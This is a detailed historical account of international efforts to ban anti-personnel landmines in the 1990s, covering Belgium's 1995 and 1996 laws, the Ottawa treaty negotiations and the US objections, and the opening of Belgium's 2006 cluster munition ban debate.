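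Published totals often combined full and partial moratoria. In September 1995 Leahy counted 28 countries that had stopped "all or most" of their exports. In May 1996 the White House's *U.S. Efforts to Address the Problem of Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1996) put the number at more than 30, also without separating the two kinds. Judging by the stockpiles that treaty members later declared, the largest exporters after the United States had been China and Russia, and both adopted only partial moratoria. Counting countries therefore made the restriction on world supply look tighter than it was.

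A moratorium did not necessarily mean that a country had been exporting mines, and the lack of one did not necessarily mean that it still was. Human Rights Watch found that Cuba had announced no moratorium but said it had never exported a mine. Three types of Cuban mine had nevertheless turned up in Nicaragua and one in Angola. All the moratoria rested on governments' own declarations, and no international body inspected their exports. Governments seem to have mostly honored them, as Human Rights Watch wrote in 2005 that there had been almost no trade in the mines since the mid-1990s.

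### The proposal for a control regime

While the United States was urging other countries to stop exporting mines, the Clinton administration was also promoting a Pentagon plan under which some exports would resume. Officials described the plan as a multilateral control regime. Governments would move away from persistent mines, but self-destructing mines would remain legal to use and sell. The rationale was that armies would rely less on mines that stayed dangerous for decades if they could readily buy mines that soon became harmless.

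There was a reasonable case for this approach. Persistent mines caused most of the damage after wars ended, and one Army officer described American self-destructing mines as highly reliable. Armies that would never accept a total ban might have accepted a change of equipment. Even Leahy granted that it might make sense in an ideal world.

His objections, set out in the Congressional Record for September 1995, were mostly practical. The plan did not require governments to reduce their stocks of persistent mines, and it put no limit on the number of self-destructing mines they could use. Tens of millions of persistent mines were already in storage, and few governments would destroy them to buy more expensive replacements. Guerrilla forces had even less reason to pay extra. The mines that the Pentagon sold abroad in the five years before the moratorium averaged about $64 each, while the cheapest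 mines on the market cost $2 or $3.

Leahy also doubted that self-destructing mines were reliable. Aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of mines, and he warned of a failure rate of 2 or 3%. At that rate, 200 to 300 of every 10,000 mines would fail to destroy themselves. He said many self-destructing mines had failed in the 1991 Gulf War, so he wanted any new international rule to require a backup, such as a battery that runs down.

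His last objection was that if governments treated some anti-personnel mines as acceptable, it would become very hard to persuade them to give up the whole category. An Oregon newspaper editorial, which Leahy entered into the Congressional Record, reported that many people saw the plan as a self-serving promotion of American products.

Section 1365 obstructed the plan because it covered every type of anti-personnel mine. *Defense News*, a trade newspaper, reported in July 1995 that the administration would allow sales of some advanced mines if the export ban ended on schedule in 1996. Congress extended the ban twice that year. In May 1996 Clinton announced an effort to end the use of all anti-personnel mines worldwide. A later American statement, published by the Acronym Institute, conceded that experience had shown that misuse of the mines "cannot effectively be regulated or controlled".

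The partial moratoria of the European Union, Russia and China kept the plan's distinction between mines that self-destruct and mines that do not. In 2004 the administration of George W. Bush tried again, proposing that the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament negotiate a ban on exports of mines that do not self-destruct. Human Rights Watch reports that several members of the Mine Ban Treaty replied that they could not accept a lower standard than the one they had already adopted.

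### Whether the American law caused the others

American officials and legislators credited the United States with prompting other countries' moratoria. The White House wrote that the government had urged other countries to adopt moratoria and that more than 30 "have joined us". Evans's bill of June 1994 listed eight governments that had announced export moratoria after the American law. Those moratoria did follow the law, but the timing doesn't show how much the law, rather than the campaign against mines, influenced them, because the International Campaign to Ban Landmines also dates from October 1992.

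Other accounts explained the moratoria differently. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines*, a survey from the mid-1990s, attributed them to the General Assembly's 1993 resolution and to pressure from campaigners. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, said in 1995 that several countries had heeded the Assembly's call. Leahy himself shared the credit with a campaign of 350 non-governmental organisations in at least 30 countries. These explanations are partly compatible, because the United States helped to sponsor the resolutions and could influence other governments both through them and by example.

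France stopped exporting landmines by July 1993, before the General Assembly had adopted any resolution on the matter. The American law may have prompted the decision, but France also had its own reasons. Handicap International, a founder of the campaign, was French, and the French government had formally requested the CCW review conference. The European Parliament called for a five-year moratorium, when the American one was due to last only one year.

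The choice of measure is better evidence of American influence. Many governments began as the United States had, by suspending exports, though they could have begun by limiting production or use. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because exports were the easiest thing for most of them to give up, and they might well have started there without an American example.

The American law probably brought the other export moratoria forward and gave the General Assembly a concrete measure to recommend. It had less influence over how strict each government's restrictions were. Russia and China limited their moratoria to certain mines, although the American one covered them all. Some smaller countries went further than the United States. In March 1995 Belgium outlawed the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines, five months before the US Senate voted for a one-year pause in use that never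 took effect.

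## Belgium's 1995 landmine law and other early national bans

On 9 March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the production, trade and use of anti-personnel mines in a single law. The ban was permanent for companies and private citizens, but for the army it was a five-year moratorium that did not cover mines already in army depots. Members of parliament wrote the law and passed it over the defence ministry's objections.

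### The bill in parliament

Senators Roger Lallemand and Martine Dardenne tabled the bill with seven colleagues on 10 March 1994. *Voorstel van wet betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (Lallemand and Dardenne, 1994) argues that the CCW's rules on mines would be hard to apply, because nobody could effectively monitor the countries that used mines or compel them to obey. The senators hoped that a national ban would influence the conference due to review the CCW in 1995.

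The bill amended a 1933 law on making, trading and carrying weapons. Adding mines to that law's list of prohibited weapons would still have left the army free to buy them, because article 22 exempted orders for the state. The senators therefore added a rule to article 22 that barred the state from using, acquiring or supplying anti-personnel mines for five years, except to train specialists in mine clearance. The King, in practice the government, could renew the ban for another five years.

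The definition covered any device placed on, under or near a surface and designed or adapted to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The word "adapted" extended it to antitank mines altered to react to a person's weight and to cluster submunitions deliberately set to lie on the ground until a person triggered them. Submunitions that accidentally failed to explode seem to have fallen outside it.

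The Senate passed the bill on 19 January 1995. Its version, printed in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* (1995), added mines to a list of prohibited weapons that included daggers, sword-sticks and folding guns. The Senate also required the whole cabinet to discuss any renewal of the ban as it applied to the state.

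The defence minister had asked the Senate to let the army use mines in an emergency. The Senate's justice committee refused because it considered the exception unnecessary, since the army could use even prohibited weapons in a case of force majeure. Members questioned this reasoning when the bill reached the justice committee of the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, on 15 February. Coveliers (1995) recorded the debate in *Wetsontwerp betreffende anti-personenmijnen, valstrikmijnen en soortgelijke mechanismen* and was one of the sharpest questioners. He supported the bill but asked for the legal basis of the emergency exception. He argued that if a weapon caused too much suffering for an ordinary war, a government could not justify using it by calling the war an emergency.

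The defence ministry's representative replied that the exception was a general principle developed by courts and legal scholars, and that it gave Belgian troops some guarantee of safety. A supporter of the ban later wrote that anyone who ordered the use of mines would have to answer for it in court. Both may have been right, since an officer could have pleaded necessity and left the judges to decide. The committee did not settle the matter or find out whether a minister who broke the ban could face criminal charges. The justice minister promised a note on ministers' liability, but it was not ready when the committee finished its report.

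The defence ministry also made three arguments against the ban as a whole:

- Mines protected soldiers. The Belgian army marked its minefields precisely so that it could lift the mines later, and the ministry thought it wrong to judge this practice by pictures from Cambodia.
- Belgium owed solidarity to its NATO allies, and President Clinton did not support so radical a ban.
- A Belgian law would not solve the problem in Cambodia or anywhere else that armies and guerrillas were laying mines.

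The third argument was correct, but the bill's supporters did not dispute it. They wanted to set an example before the CCW conference in September.

The five-year limit also survived because of that deadline. Several members disliked the limit, and one said her party would have preferred an unlimited ban. The ministry wanted it so that the government could reassess the international situation after five years. It confirmed that the government could renew the ban repeatedly, but if the cabinet did nothing, the army would get its exemption back. Members who objected still voted for the bill because they did not want to delay it. One of them, Beaufays, said it was sometimes better to advance step by step than to risk not advancing at all. The committee approved the bill unanimously.

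Belgium had also been slow to join the CCW. A new member could observe but not vote until six months after depositing its ratification. Belgium deposited its ratification on 7 February 1995, just in time for the September conference.

### The army's stocks and the Act of 1996

The sponsors of the 1995 Act had expected the army to destroy all its mines except those it needed for training. The defence ministry first told the Chamber committee that 140,000 mines remained. When a member said he had heard 340,000, the ministry's representative confirmed the higher number. He promised to destroy just over 100,000 in a first phase, although the minister had promised the Senate to destroy two thirds.

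On 25 October 1995 a new defence minister confirmed that the army would keep 120,000 mines, noting that the Act did not formally prohibit storing them. Van der Maelen (1995), in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933*, admitted that the minister was right about the law. He reported that officers wanted the mines for emergencies, and he thought a few thousand would be enough for training. He and seven colleagues proposed a bill to close this gap in the Act.

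The Chamber's defence committee debated the bill on 26 March 1996. Its report, *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933* (Cuyt, 1996), shows more doubt than there had been a year earlier. Mairesse warned that it would be dangerous for Belgium to remain "an eternal pioneer" if the rest of the world did not follow, and wanted to keep some mines to protect Belgian soldiers abroad. Eeman called it naive to give up a weapon that others would probably use without hesitation. Verhoeven replied that Belgian forces had last used such mines in Korea in 1951.

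The minister conceded that training did not require 120,000 mines. He also said the government had decided to destroy two thirds of the stock because of new NATO standards, independently of the 1995 Act. Belgium and the Netherlands were jointly negotiating a contract for a company to destroy 213,000 Belgian and 180,000 Dutch mines by the end of 1997. The 1995 Act therefore had little to do with the destruction of the first two thirds, and the new bill mattered mainly for the remaining third.

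The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp tot wijziging van de wet van 3 januari 1933* (1996), as adopted on 2 May, added stockpiling and sale to the state's prohibited activities and gave the state three years to destroy its existing mines. The minister had wanted the deadline to cover only the necessary decisions, because he could not be sure that industry would finish the work in time, but the sponsors insisted that it cover the destruction itself. In return, the army could keep mines to train clearance specialists and soldiers going on missions abroad. The bill became the Act of 24 June 1996.

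The five-year limit again stayed in place. Van Hoorebeke (1995), in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, had proposed removing it, but the committee rejected the idea by 11 votes to 1. Van der Maelen said he had no personal objection to removing the limit but did not want to break the consensus behind his own bill.

In *Letter dated 17 October 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Belgium*, Belgium's ambassador to the UN, Reyn (1996), told the Secretary-General that the two Acts had introduced "a complete ban" on use. He did not mention the time limit on the army's ban. His description was accurate at the time, but the army's ban was due to expire in 2000. Parliament removed the limit only in March 2000, in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp betreffende het definitieve verbod op antipersoonsmijnen* (2000). By then the Mine Ban Treaty had bound Belgium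 for a year, so the limit never had any practical effect.

### What the ban cost Belgium

Belgium was once a significant supplier of mines. Poudres Réunies de Belgique (PRB) made six types of anti-personnel mine and nine types of antivehicle mine, and Belgian anti-personnel mines have been found in at least eight countries, including Angola, Iraq and Somalia. According to The Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy*, production ended in 1990, and in 1993 Belgium banned transfers and PRB went bankrupt. Belgium therefore had no mine industry to oppose the 1995 Act when parliament voted on it.

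The army lost a weapon that it had not used for more than forty years. Van der Maelen said the stock consisted of old models that even governments in favour of mines expected to prohibit, because the mines did not switch themselves off. The state had to pay to destroy them, though it would have paid for most of this work anyway. The main loss was the option of laying mines around a Belgian unit abroad, and the ministry did not describe any mission on which it expected to need them.

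The army finished the destruction well over a year before the law's deadline. The Monitor dates its completion to September 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Last Belgian Land Mines Destroyed*, published before the treaty signing on 3 December, reports the army's announcement that it had destroyed the final 45 tons. In total, the army destroyed about 433,000 mines, some 93,000 more than the ministry had reported to parliament in 1995. The larger figure may include mines that the ministry had left out of its count, but the discrepancy shows how little parliament could rely on the army's numbers. At the end of 2018 Belgium still held 2,066 mines for training, which supports Van der Maelen's estimate of how many it needed.

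### Other early bans

Norway's parliament adopted a similar ban in June 1995, three months after Belgium. France and Austria followed with announcements when the CCW review conference opened in Vienna that September. Leahy (1995), in *The Conventional Weapons Review Conference*, told the US Senate that these steps by "NATO allies" contradicted the Pentagon's claim that modern armies needed anti-personnel mines. But Austria was a neutral country outside NATO, and France had not given up using mines.

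| State | Date | Legal form | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | March 1995 | Statute | Production, trade and, for five years, the army's use; stockpiling from June 1996 |
| Norway | June 1995 | Decision of parliament | Production, export and use |
| France | September 1995 | Government moratorium | Production, with destruction of stocks to begin; exports had already stopped |
| Austria | September 1995 | Government announcement, followed by a statute in force from January 1997 | Army use and stocks, then a general ban |
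| Switzerland | December 1996 | Statute on war material, in force from 1998 | General ban |
| Mozambique | February 1997 | Government declaration | Use, production and trade |
| Italy | October 1997 | Statute | General ban, including stocks |

France's 1995 moratorium on producing mines had little practical effect because production had already stopped. Government answers published by the French National Assembly date the last export to 1986 and the export moratorium to February 1993. In another answer, probably from early 1997, the government said that France had neither produced nor exported mines for more than ten years. The same answer announced that France would give up using mines except when absolutely necessary to protect its forces. The Belgian defence minister had asked for a very similar exception, but the Belgian Senate had refused to write it into law. France started destroying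 its stock in September 1996, a year after announcing that it would, and finished in December 1999.

Mozambique's declaration could stop new mine-laying but did nothing about the many mines already in the ground, so the country had more to gain from a treaty that would bring help with clearance. Italy had the most to lose commercially, as its companies had been among the world's leading producers. Its law came a month after governments agreed on the text of the Mine Ban Treaty, so the law could not have shaped the negotiation.

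### What the bans gave the treaty's negotiators

Belgium's law and the later treaty define the weapon in nearly the same words, set a deadline for destroying stocks, and allow a limited number of mines for training. The treaty's drafters did not necessarily copy Belgium, since much of the shared definition was already in the CCW's 1980 protocol. Belgium's more useful contribution was probably its experience with the 1995 Act, when the army took a missing word as permission to keep 120,000 mines. A treaty that banned use without mentioning stockpiles would have let every member's army do the same.

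The early bans also gave some governments a reason to want a treaty, since a state that had already given up its own mines lost nothing more if others did the same. At the Vienna conference, Belgium and Norway were among the four states that backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a total ban. Norway later hosted the final treaty negotiations, and Belgium organised one of the preparatory meetings, the 1997 Brussels conference. The treaty's preamble acknowledges the earlier national measures. *1997 convention sur les mines anti personnel* (Croix-Rouge de Belgique, 1997) reproduces the preamble in French.

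Other allies were slower to change their positions. In October 1994 Britain still called landmines "a legitimate defensive weapon when used responsibly", according to the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 24 October 1994 vol 248 c433W* (1994). The UK Parliament's *HC Deb 03 May 1995 vol 259 cc306-7* (1995) records that in April 1995, a month after the Belgian Act, the European Union's foreign ministers agreed on a joint action that included common aims for strengthening the CCW protocol. The joint action restricted exports but left members free to use mines.

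Belgium showed that a NATO member could ban anti-personnel mines and remain in the alliance. The defence minister told the Chamber committee in 1996 that the government had already relied on the ban in UN and NATO operations to oppose any rules of engagement that would have let Belgian troops lay mines. When one member asked what would happen if an ally used mines in a joint operation, the minister's answer covered only Belgium's own soldiers. The precedent was weakest for the states that most wanted to keep their mines. Belgium had no hostile neighbour and no frontier to mine, so its example did not show how South Korea or Finland could defend a border without them.

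## The Ottawa landmine negotiations of 1996 and 1997

Governments that had given up anti-personnel mines first pressed for a wider ban at the CCW's review conference, which opened in Vienna in September 1995 and closed in Geneva on 3 May 1996. Nearly half of the 51 states at the final session supported a total ban, according to *Third Session of the Review Conference of States Parties*, a report in the International Review of the Red Cross. Because decisions required consensus, the conference only tightened the existing limits on use. Sixteen months later, about 90 governments agreed on a total ban at a conference in Oslo where no single state could block the text.

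### The amended protocol of May 1996

The review conference rewrote Protocol II, the CCW's rules on mines. Naidoo and McMillin (1997), in *Towards Ottawa*, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998) set out the main changes:

- The rules now cover civil wars on a member's territory, and they apply to rebels as well as governments.
- Armies may not use anti-personnel mines that a common metal detector cannot find. The minimum is a signal equal to 8 grams of iron.
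- Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that disables them within 120. One in ten may fail to self-destruct, but only one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.
- Armies may lay persistent anti-personnel mines only in marked and monitored areas that keep civilians out.
- Members may not transfer prohibited mines to anyone, or any anti-personnel mines to governments that have not accepted the protocol's obligations.
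- Whoever lays mines must clear them or maintain the minefield.

These changes improved on the 1980 text, especially the extension to civil wars. The Senate committee thought that if armies had fully observed such rules for the previous thirty years, there would be little or no landmine problem. But the ICRC's study of 26 conflicts, which Naidoo and McMillin quote, found few cases in which armies had used anti-personnel mines in line with international law.

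Supporters of a ban also objected to the new definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. A government could claim that a mine had some other primary purpose, such as destroying tanks, and so escape the stricter rules. The requirement that mines be detectable would not take full effect until nine years after the protocol came into force. Members could still make and stockpile mines, and there were no inspections.

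The protocol's weak terms kept the major military powers involved, including Russia and China, which would not have accepted a ban. According to a United Nations record of the conference, Russia's delegate welcomed the text as a significant contribution to humanitarian law, and China's delegate explained how his government would interpret it.

### Axworthy's invitation

As the review conference closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, and his staff had concluded that the requirement for consensus in the UN forums would defeat any proposed ban, according to the lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen.

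The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. Fifty states took part fully, including the United States, Britain and France, and 24 more sent observers, including Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. China is not listed in either group. The participants endorsed a declaration that called for a binding ban at the earliest possible date but set no deadline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*, they had tried and failed to agree on a deadline, and the United States opposed setting one.

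In his closing speech, Axworthy set a deadline himself by inviting all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. This gave them fourteen months to write it. The date appeared in a separate "Chairman's Agenda for Action", which Canada's disarmament ambassador sent to the UN with the declaration. *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada* (Moher, 1996) shows that the agenda also divided up the work. Austria would write a first draft, Canada would look at verification, and Belgium would host a follow-up conference in June.

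The invitation surprised the delegations. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall that only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban at the time, and that many people considered the amended protocol the strictest agreement possible. Both men worked for the ICRC and were in its delegation at Oslo. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL immediately backed Axworthy.

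A core group of committed governments from several regions, including Colombia and the Philippines, began meeting informally to steer the process. The General Assembly soon gave them something close to a mandate. The United States introduced a draft resolution on 4 November, according to United Nations records, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 December as resolution 51/45 S. The resolution urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding agreement to ban the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. A press release from the United Nations (1996) gives the vote as 155 to 0, with ten abstentions: Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey.

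The resolution called for negotiations to finish "as soon as possible" but did not specify where they should take place, so Canada and its partners could cite it in support of their own process and the United States could cite it in support of talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference worked by consensus, and in the spring and summer of 1997 its members blocked one another's proposals and never agreed to take up mines. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin 1997), a report on the Oslo talks, cites sources close to Canada who said Ottawa wanted this result, at least until the ban treaty was ready. If so, the consensus rule helped Canada by preventing a rival negotiation.

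### Vienna, Bonn and Brussels

Austria circulated its draft within weeks of Axworthy's speech, borrowing from the CCW negotiations and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. The draft kept the word "primarily" in the definition. When 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997, they were about evenly split on whether to remove the word. The ICRC and the ICBL argued strongly for removing it, and more governments came to agree over the following weeks.

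Austria's second draft, dated 14 March, replaced "primarily" with a statement that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device, a mechanism that sets off the mine when someone tampers with it. The Senate committee later alleged that Austria wrote this exemption so that it could keep selling such a device. Maslen and Herby instead trace the wording to a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made when they adopted the amended protocol.

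Verification divided the supporters of the ban more deeply. Germany wanted procedures closer to those of arms control treaties, and Mexico led the opposition. Germany hosted a meeting on the subject in Bonn on 24 and 25 April, which 121 countries attended, but it ended without agreement. The ICRC favoured independent investigation of reported mine use, but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban, since states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification.

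Meanwhile, support was growing in Africa, where 18 of 53 states had a landmine problem. Most participants at an Organisation of African Unity conference in South Africa in May backed the Ottawa process.

At the follow-up conference in Brussels, from 24 to 27 June, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiles and help with clearance. They forwarded Austria's third draft to Oslo for final negotiation and confirmed the goal of signing a treaty by the end of the year.

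### How the coalition removed the veto

Norway, the host of the final conference, proposed rules that differed from the CCW's practice in two ways. Only states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration could take part fully and vote, while others could attend as observers. If the participants could not reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority. The rules followed those used to negotiate the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, so majority voting already had a precedent in humanitarian law.

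States chose whether to take part fully, and those opposed to any ban did not, so they had no vote. Under the two-thirds voting rule, no single participant could block the text. Ninety states took part fully and 32 observed. If all 90 had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes, so 31 states could have defeated it.

These numbers put the United States in a weak position, because in Oslo, unlike in the CCW, it had to persuade most of the delegations. Velin reports that the African states could together deny it a two-thirds majority. But her list of full participants includes only 26 African countries, so they would have needed about five allies. Many other delegations also wanted a treaty without exceptions.

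The Oslo conference never voted. It adopted its rules by consensus on the first day, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*, and elected Jacob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador in Geneva, as president. Selebi and the delegates who chaired the smaller working groups judged where the majority stood and moved on. Delegations tabled at least 57 amendments, but a minority could not hold out because everyone knew that a vote was possible. Naidoo and McMillin describe the process as "open to all, but hostage to no-one".

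### What the United States asked for

The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would join the Oslo negotiations, two weeks before they opened. Its delegation arrived with five conditions, which the Senate committee's report calls "red lines". They concerned Korea, mixed mine packs, timing, withdrawal and verification. The delegation worked with Germany on verification and won more detailed reporting and clearer procedures for fact-finding missions.

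In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) described 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies facing an army of one million, only 27 miles from Seoul. He said mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came, and that those along the demilitarised zone lay in marked areas where no civilians lived. The Americans proposed exempting forces serving under a United Nations command where it had concluded an armistice, which in practice meant Korea. They were also willing to limit the number of mines.

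The military argument for a Korean exception was serious but incomplete, because American plans also involved scattering mines south of the zone. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded a corps in Korea, warned that refugees and counter-attacking troops would have to cross them. Most delegations objected to any exception. Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and a concession on Korea would have made such requests harder to refuse. Late in the talks, the Americans gave up the Korean exception and asked for a long delay instead.

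American forces delivered most of their antitank mines in mixed packs, with anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path. One Air Force bomb, the Gator, held 72 antitank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cited modelling in which soldiers took nearly ten times as long to breach a mixed minefield as one with antitank mines alone. The anti-personnel mines were all self-destructing, and troops could not separate them from the rest of the pack. Clinton complained that the treaty allowed other countries' ways of protecting antitank mines while banning America's.

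The American delegation tried to solve the problem by changing the definition of an anti-handling device. The draft covered devices attached to, linked to or placed under a mine, and the Americans wanted to add "or near", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. An anti-personnel mine near an antitank mine would then have counted as an anti-handling device. One negotiator compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and other delegates asked how close "near" meant.

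The majority of the Senate committee agreed with the decision not to sign, but called the argument for exempting mines packed with antitank mines "indefensible and illogical", noting that the government's own policy documents classed them as anti-personnel mines. At the end of the conference, the delegation also dropped the condition that the exempt mines must self-destruct. The committee pointed out that this wording would have let any country pack hundreds of persistent mines into a canister with a single antitank mine.

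The first American proposal was to delay the treaty's entry into force until 60 countries had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and three quarters of the historic producers and users of mines. This would have made the treaty nearly universal before it bound anyone, but it would also have restored the veto that Russia and China had lost under the Ottawa process.

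When this failed, the Americans asked for the right to defer the main bans for up to nine years while they developed alternatives. This request came closest to succeeding. Japan also wanted a deferral, and the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, called Clinton late one night to discuss dropping all the other demands. The ICBL and the governments most committed to the ban denounced the idea because it would have let a state join the treaty and keep using mines. Delegates considered a transition period open to everyone, but the Americans said that the version under discussion would not be enough for them to join early.

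Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States wanted the same right in the landmine treaty, even in wartime, as part of self-defence. Austria's first draft had offered this, with 90 days' notice. Other governments replied that a state would be most tempted to leave during a war, when civilians most needed the ban. Some wanted no right of withdrawal. Mexico suggested a compromise, taken from the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, that allowed withdrawal but delayed its effect until any current conflict was over.

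Some governments were willing to make concessions, and Australia, Germany and Spain supported parts of the American position. An American signature would have made the treaty stronger. But delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so a weaker text would gain one major power at most. Clinton also had little room to compromise. Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* quotes a retired general as saying that the president "couldn't take on the Chiefs", and judges that the Senate would never have ratified the treaty against their advice.

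On 16 September the Americans obtained a 24-hour pause for consultations. The next day they withdrew their proposals and the conference agreed on the text, which it formally adopted on 18 September. Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

### The argument for the Conference on Disarmament

Clinton's broader objection was that nobody would solve the problem without the countries that made and sold mines. His administration therefore wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, starting with a ban on exports. The Conference's 61 members included Russia and China. More than half had not committed to signing the Ottawa treaty, and American officials said those countries accounted for at least half of all past activity involving the mines.

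Clinton was right about Russia and China when he said that none of the major producers had been in Oslo, but Italy, long one of the leading producers, took part fully. The Senate committee added that the amended protocol would do more good than the treaty because it would restrain the armies that relied on mines. The committee also complained that few delegations in Oslo had brought military representatives, and warned that a treaty that made its members feel less secure would not last.

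Supporters of the ban replied that the Conference would probably produce very little, and diplomats expected at most a ban on transfers. Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world, were not members of the Conference. Selebi said that South Africa would oppose anything there short of a total ban.

The ICRC went further, arguing that a ban could influence even states that had not joined it. The vast majority of states had observed the 1899 ban on expanding "dum-dum" bullets and the 1925 ban on gas warfare, although two major powers had voted against the first and some states took decades to ratify the second. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because armies may have avoided gas for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation, which hardly applies to a defensive weapon like a mine.

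The critics correctly predicted which countries would stay out, but their alternative, negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament, failed because the conference stayed deadlocked. In practice, the choice for Russia and China was between the amended protocol and no agreement, and the Ottawa treaty left the protocol in force. The treaty's preamble calls on states to ratify both agreements.

### What the treaty requires

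Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help or encourage anyone else to do so. The treaty defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. The ban covers self-destructing mines and improvised devices that fit this definition.

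The negotiators made the rules stricter than Austria's first draft in some respects and more lenient in others:

| Provision | Austria's first draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Designed" to be set off by a person |
| Destroying stockpiles | 1 year, with a possible 1-year deferral | 4 years |
| Clearing mined areas | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | 10 years, with renewable extensions of up to 10 years |
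| Reservations | None | None |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice if supreme interests are at risk | 6 months' notice, with no release during a war |

The final terms gave members more time and left them fewer ways to avoid complying. The clearance deadline had to be flexible because heavily mined countries might otherwise have stayed out for fear of breaking the treaty. A majority of the members voting must approve each extension. The deadline for destroying stockpiles, which runs from the date the treaty enters into force for each member, has no extension procedure. According to Landmine Monitor's *Ban Policy* (2013), members had destroyed more than 47 million stockpiled mines by 2013, but Belarus, Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines.

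The treaty lets states keep mines for training in detection and clearance, but only the "minimum number absolutely necessary". It gives no figure, though several governments said in Oslo that this meant one or two thousand. In 2013 Finland, Bangladesh and Turkey each held more than 12,000.

Compliance depends mainly on members' own reports, which they must file within 180 days and then every year. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, and the other has 28 days to answer. A majority of members can then send a fact-finding mission, which the suspected state must admit. The members can request corrective action, but the treaty sets no penalty for refusing. Landmine Monitor found that no member had formally used the procedure by 2013, despite serious allegations that Yemeni government forces had laid mines in 2011. Each member must also punish violations by people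 under its jurisdiction.

Because the treaty bans reservations, a government cannot join while exempting itself from a particular article. In Oslo, several states tried and failed to delete this rule or suspend it during armed conflict.

A member can still leave the treaty under Article 20 by notifying the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explaining its reasons. The notice period is six months, half as long as the CCW's, but a state that is at war when the period ends remains bound until the war is over. A government that expects to need anti-personnel mines in a war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the fighting starts.

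On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty*. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it at the signing. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to come into force, a number that some delegations in Oslo had thought too high and others too low. It reached that total in September 1998 and came into force on 1 March 1999.

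## National cluster munition bans and moratoria of 2006 to 2008

On 16 February 2006, Belgium's parliament passed the first national ban on cluster munitions, almost eleven years after its ban on anti-personnel mines. The Mine Ban Treaty did not cover cluster munitions, because it applies only to devices designed for a person to set off. A few months after the Belgian vote, Norway suspended use of its own cluster munitions, and in November 2006 it invited other governments to negotiate a treaty.

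### The Belgian bill

In March 2005 the Belgian branch of Handicap International asked the Senate to work towards a ban, according to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009). The next month Senator Philippe Mahoux tabled a bill to add submunitions to the 1933 law that parliament had amended in 1995 to ban mines. The Senate passed the bill in July. The French deputy Blum, in *convention sur les armes classiques produisant des effets traumatiques*, told his government that the vote was unanimous.

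The bill met more resistance in the Chamber of Representatives. Belgium's only mine producer had closed before the 1995 debate, but this time a Belgian firm, Forges de Zeebrugge, stood to lose a contract. *Projet de loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933* (Van der Maelen, 2006) records the committee's debate, in which Van der Maelen was also one of the ban's main defenders. Forges de Zeebrugge was developing a rocket for Germany's Tiger attack helicopter. Each rocket carried eight submunitions, each with two independent fuzes, one that worked on impact and one that destroyed the submunition 35 seconds after release. The firm aimed for 99% reliability, which would mean one dud for every 12 or 13 rockets.

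Jean-Claude Lacroix, who spoke for the Belgian defence industry, said the German programme made up 40% of the firm's turnover for at least four years. The firm employed 55 people, and he put the total jobs involved at 250. He asked parliament to exempt munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if these were guided and had a self-destruct or neutralising device that was 99% effective. He said that only 5 of about 150 known types had so few submunitions, and that a neighbouring country would take over production at once if Belgium stopped.

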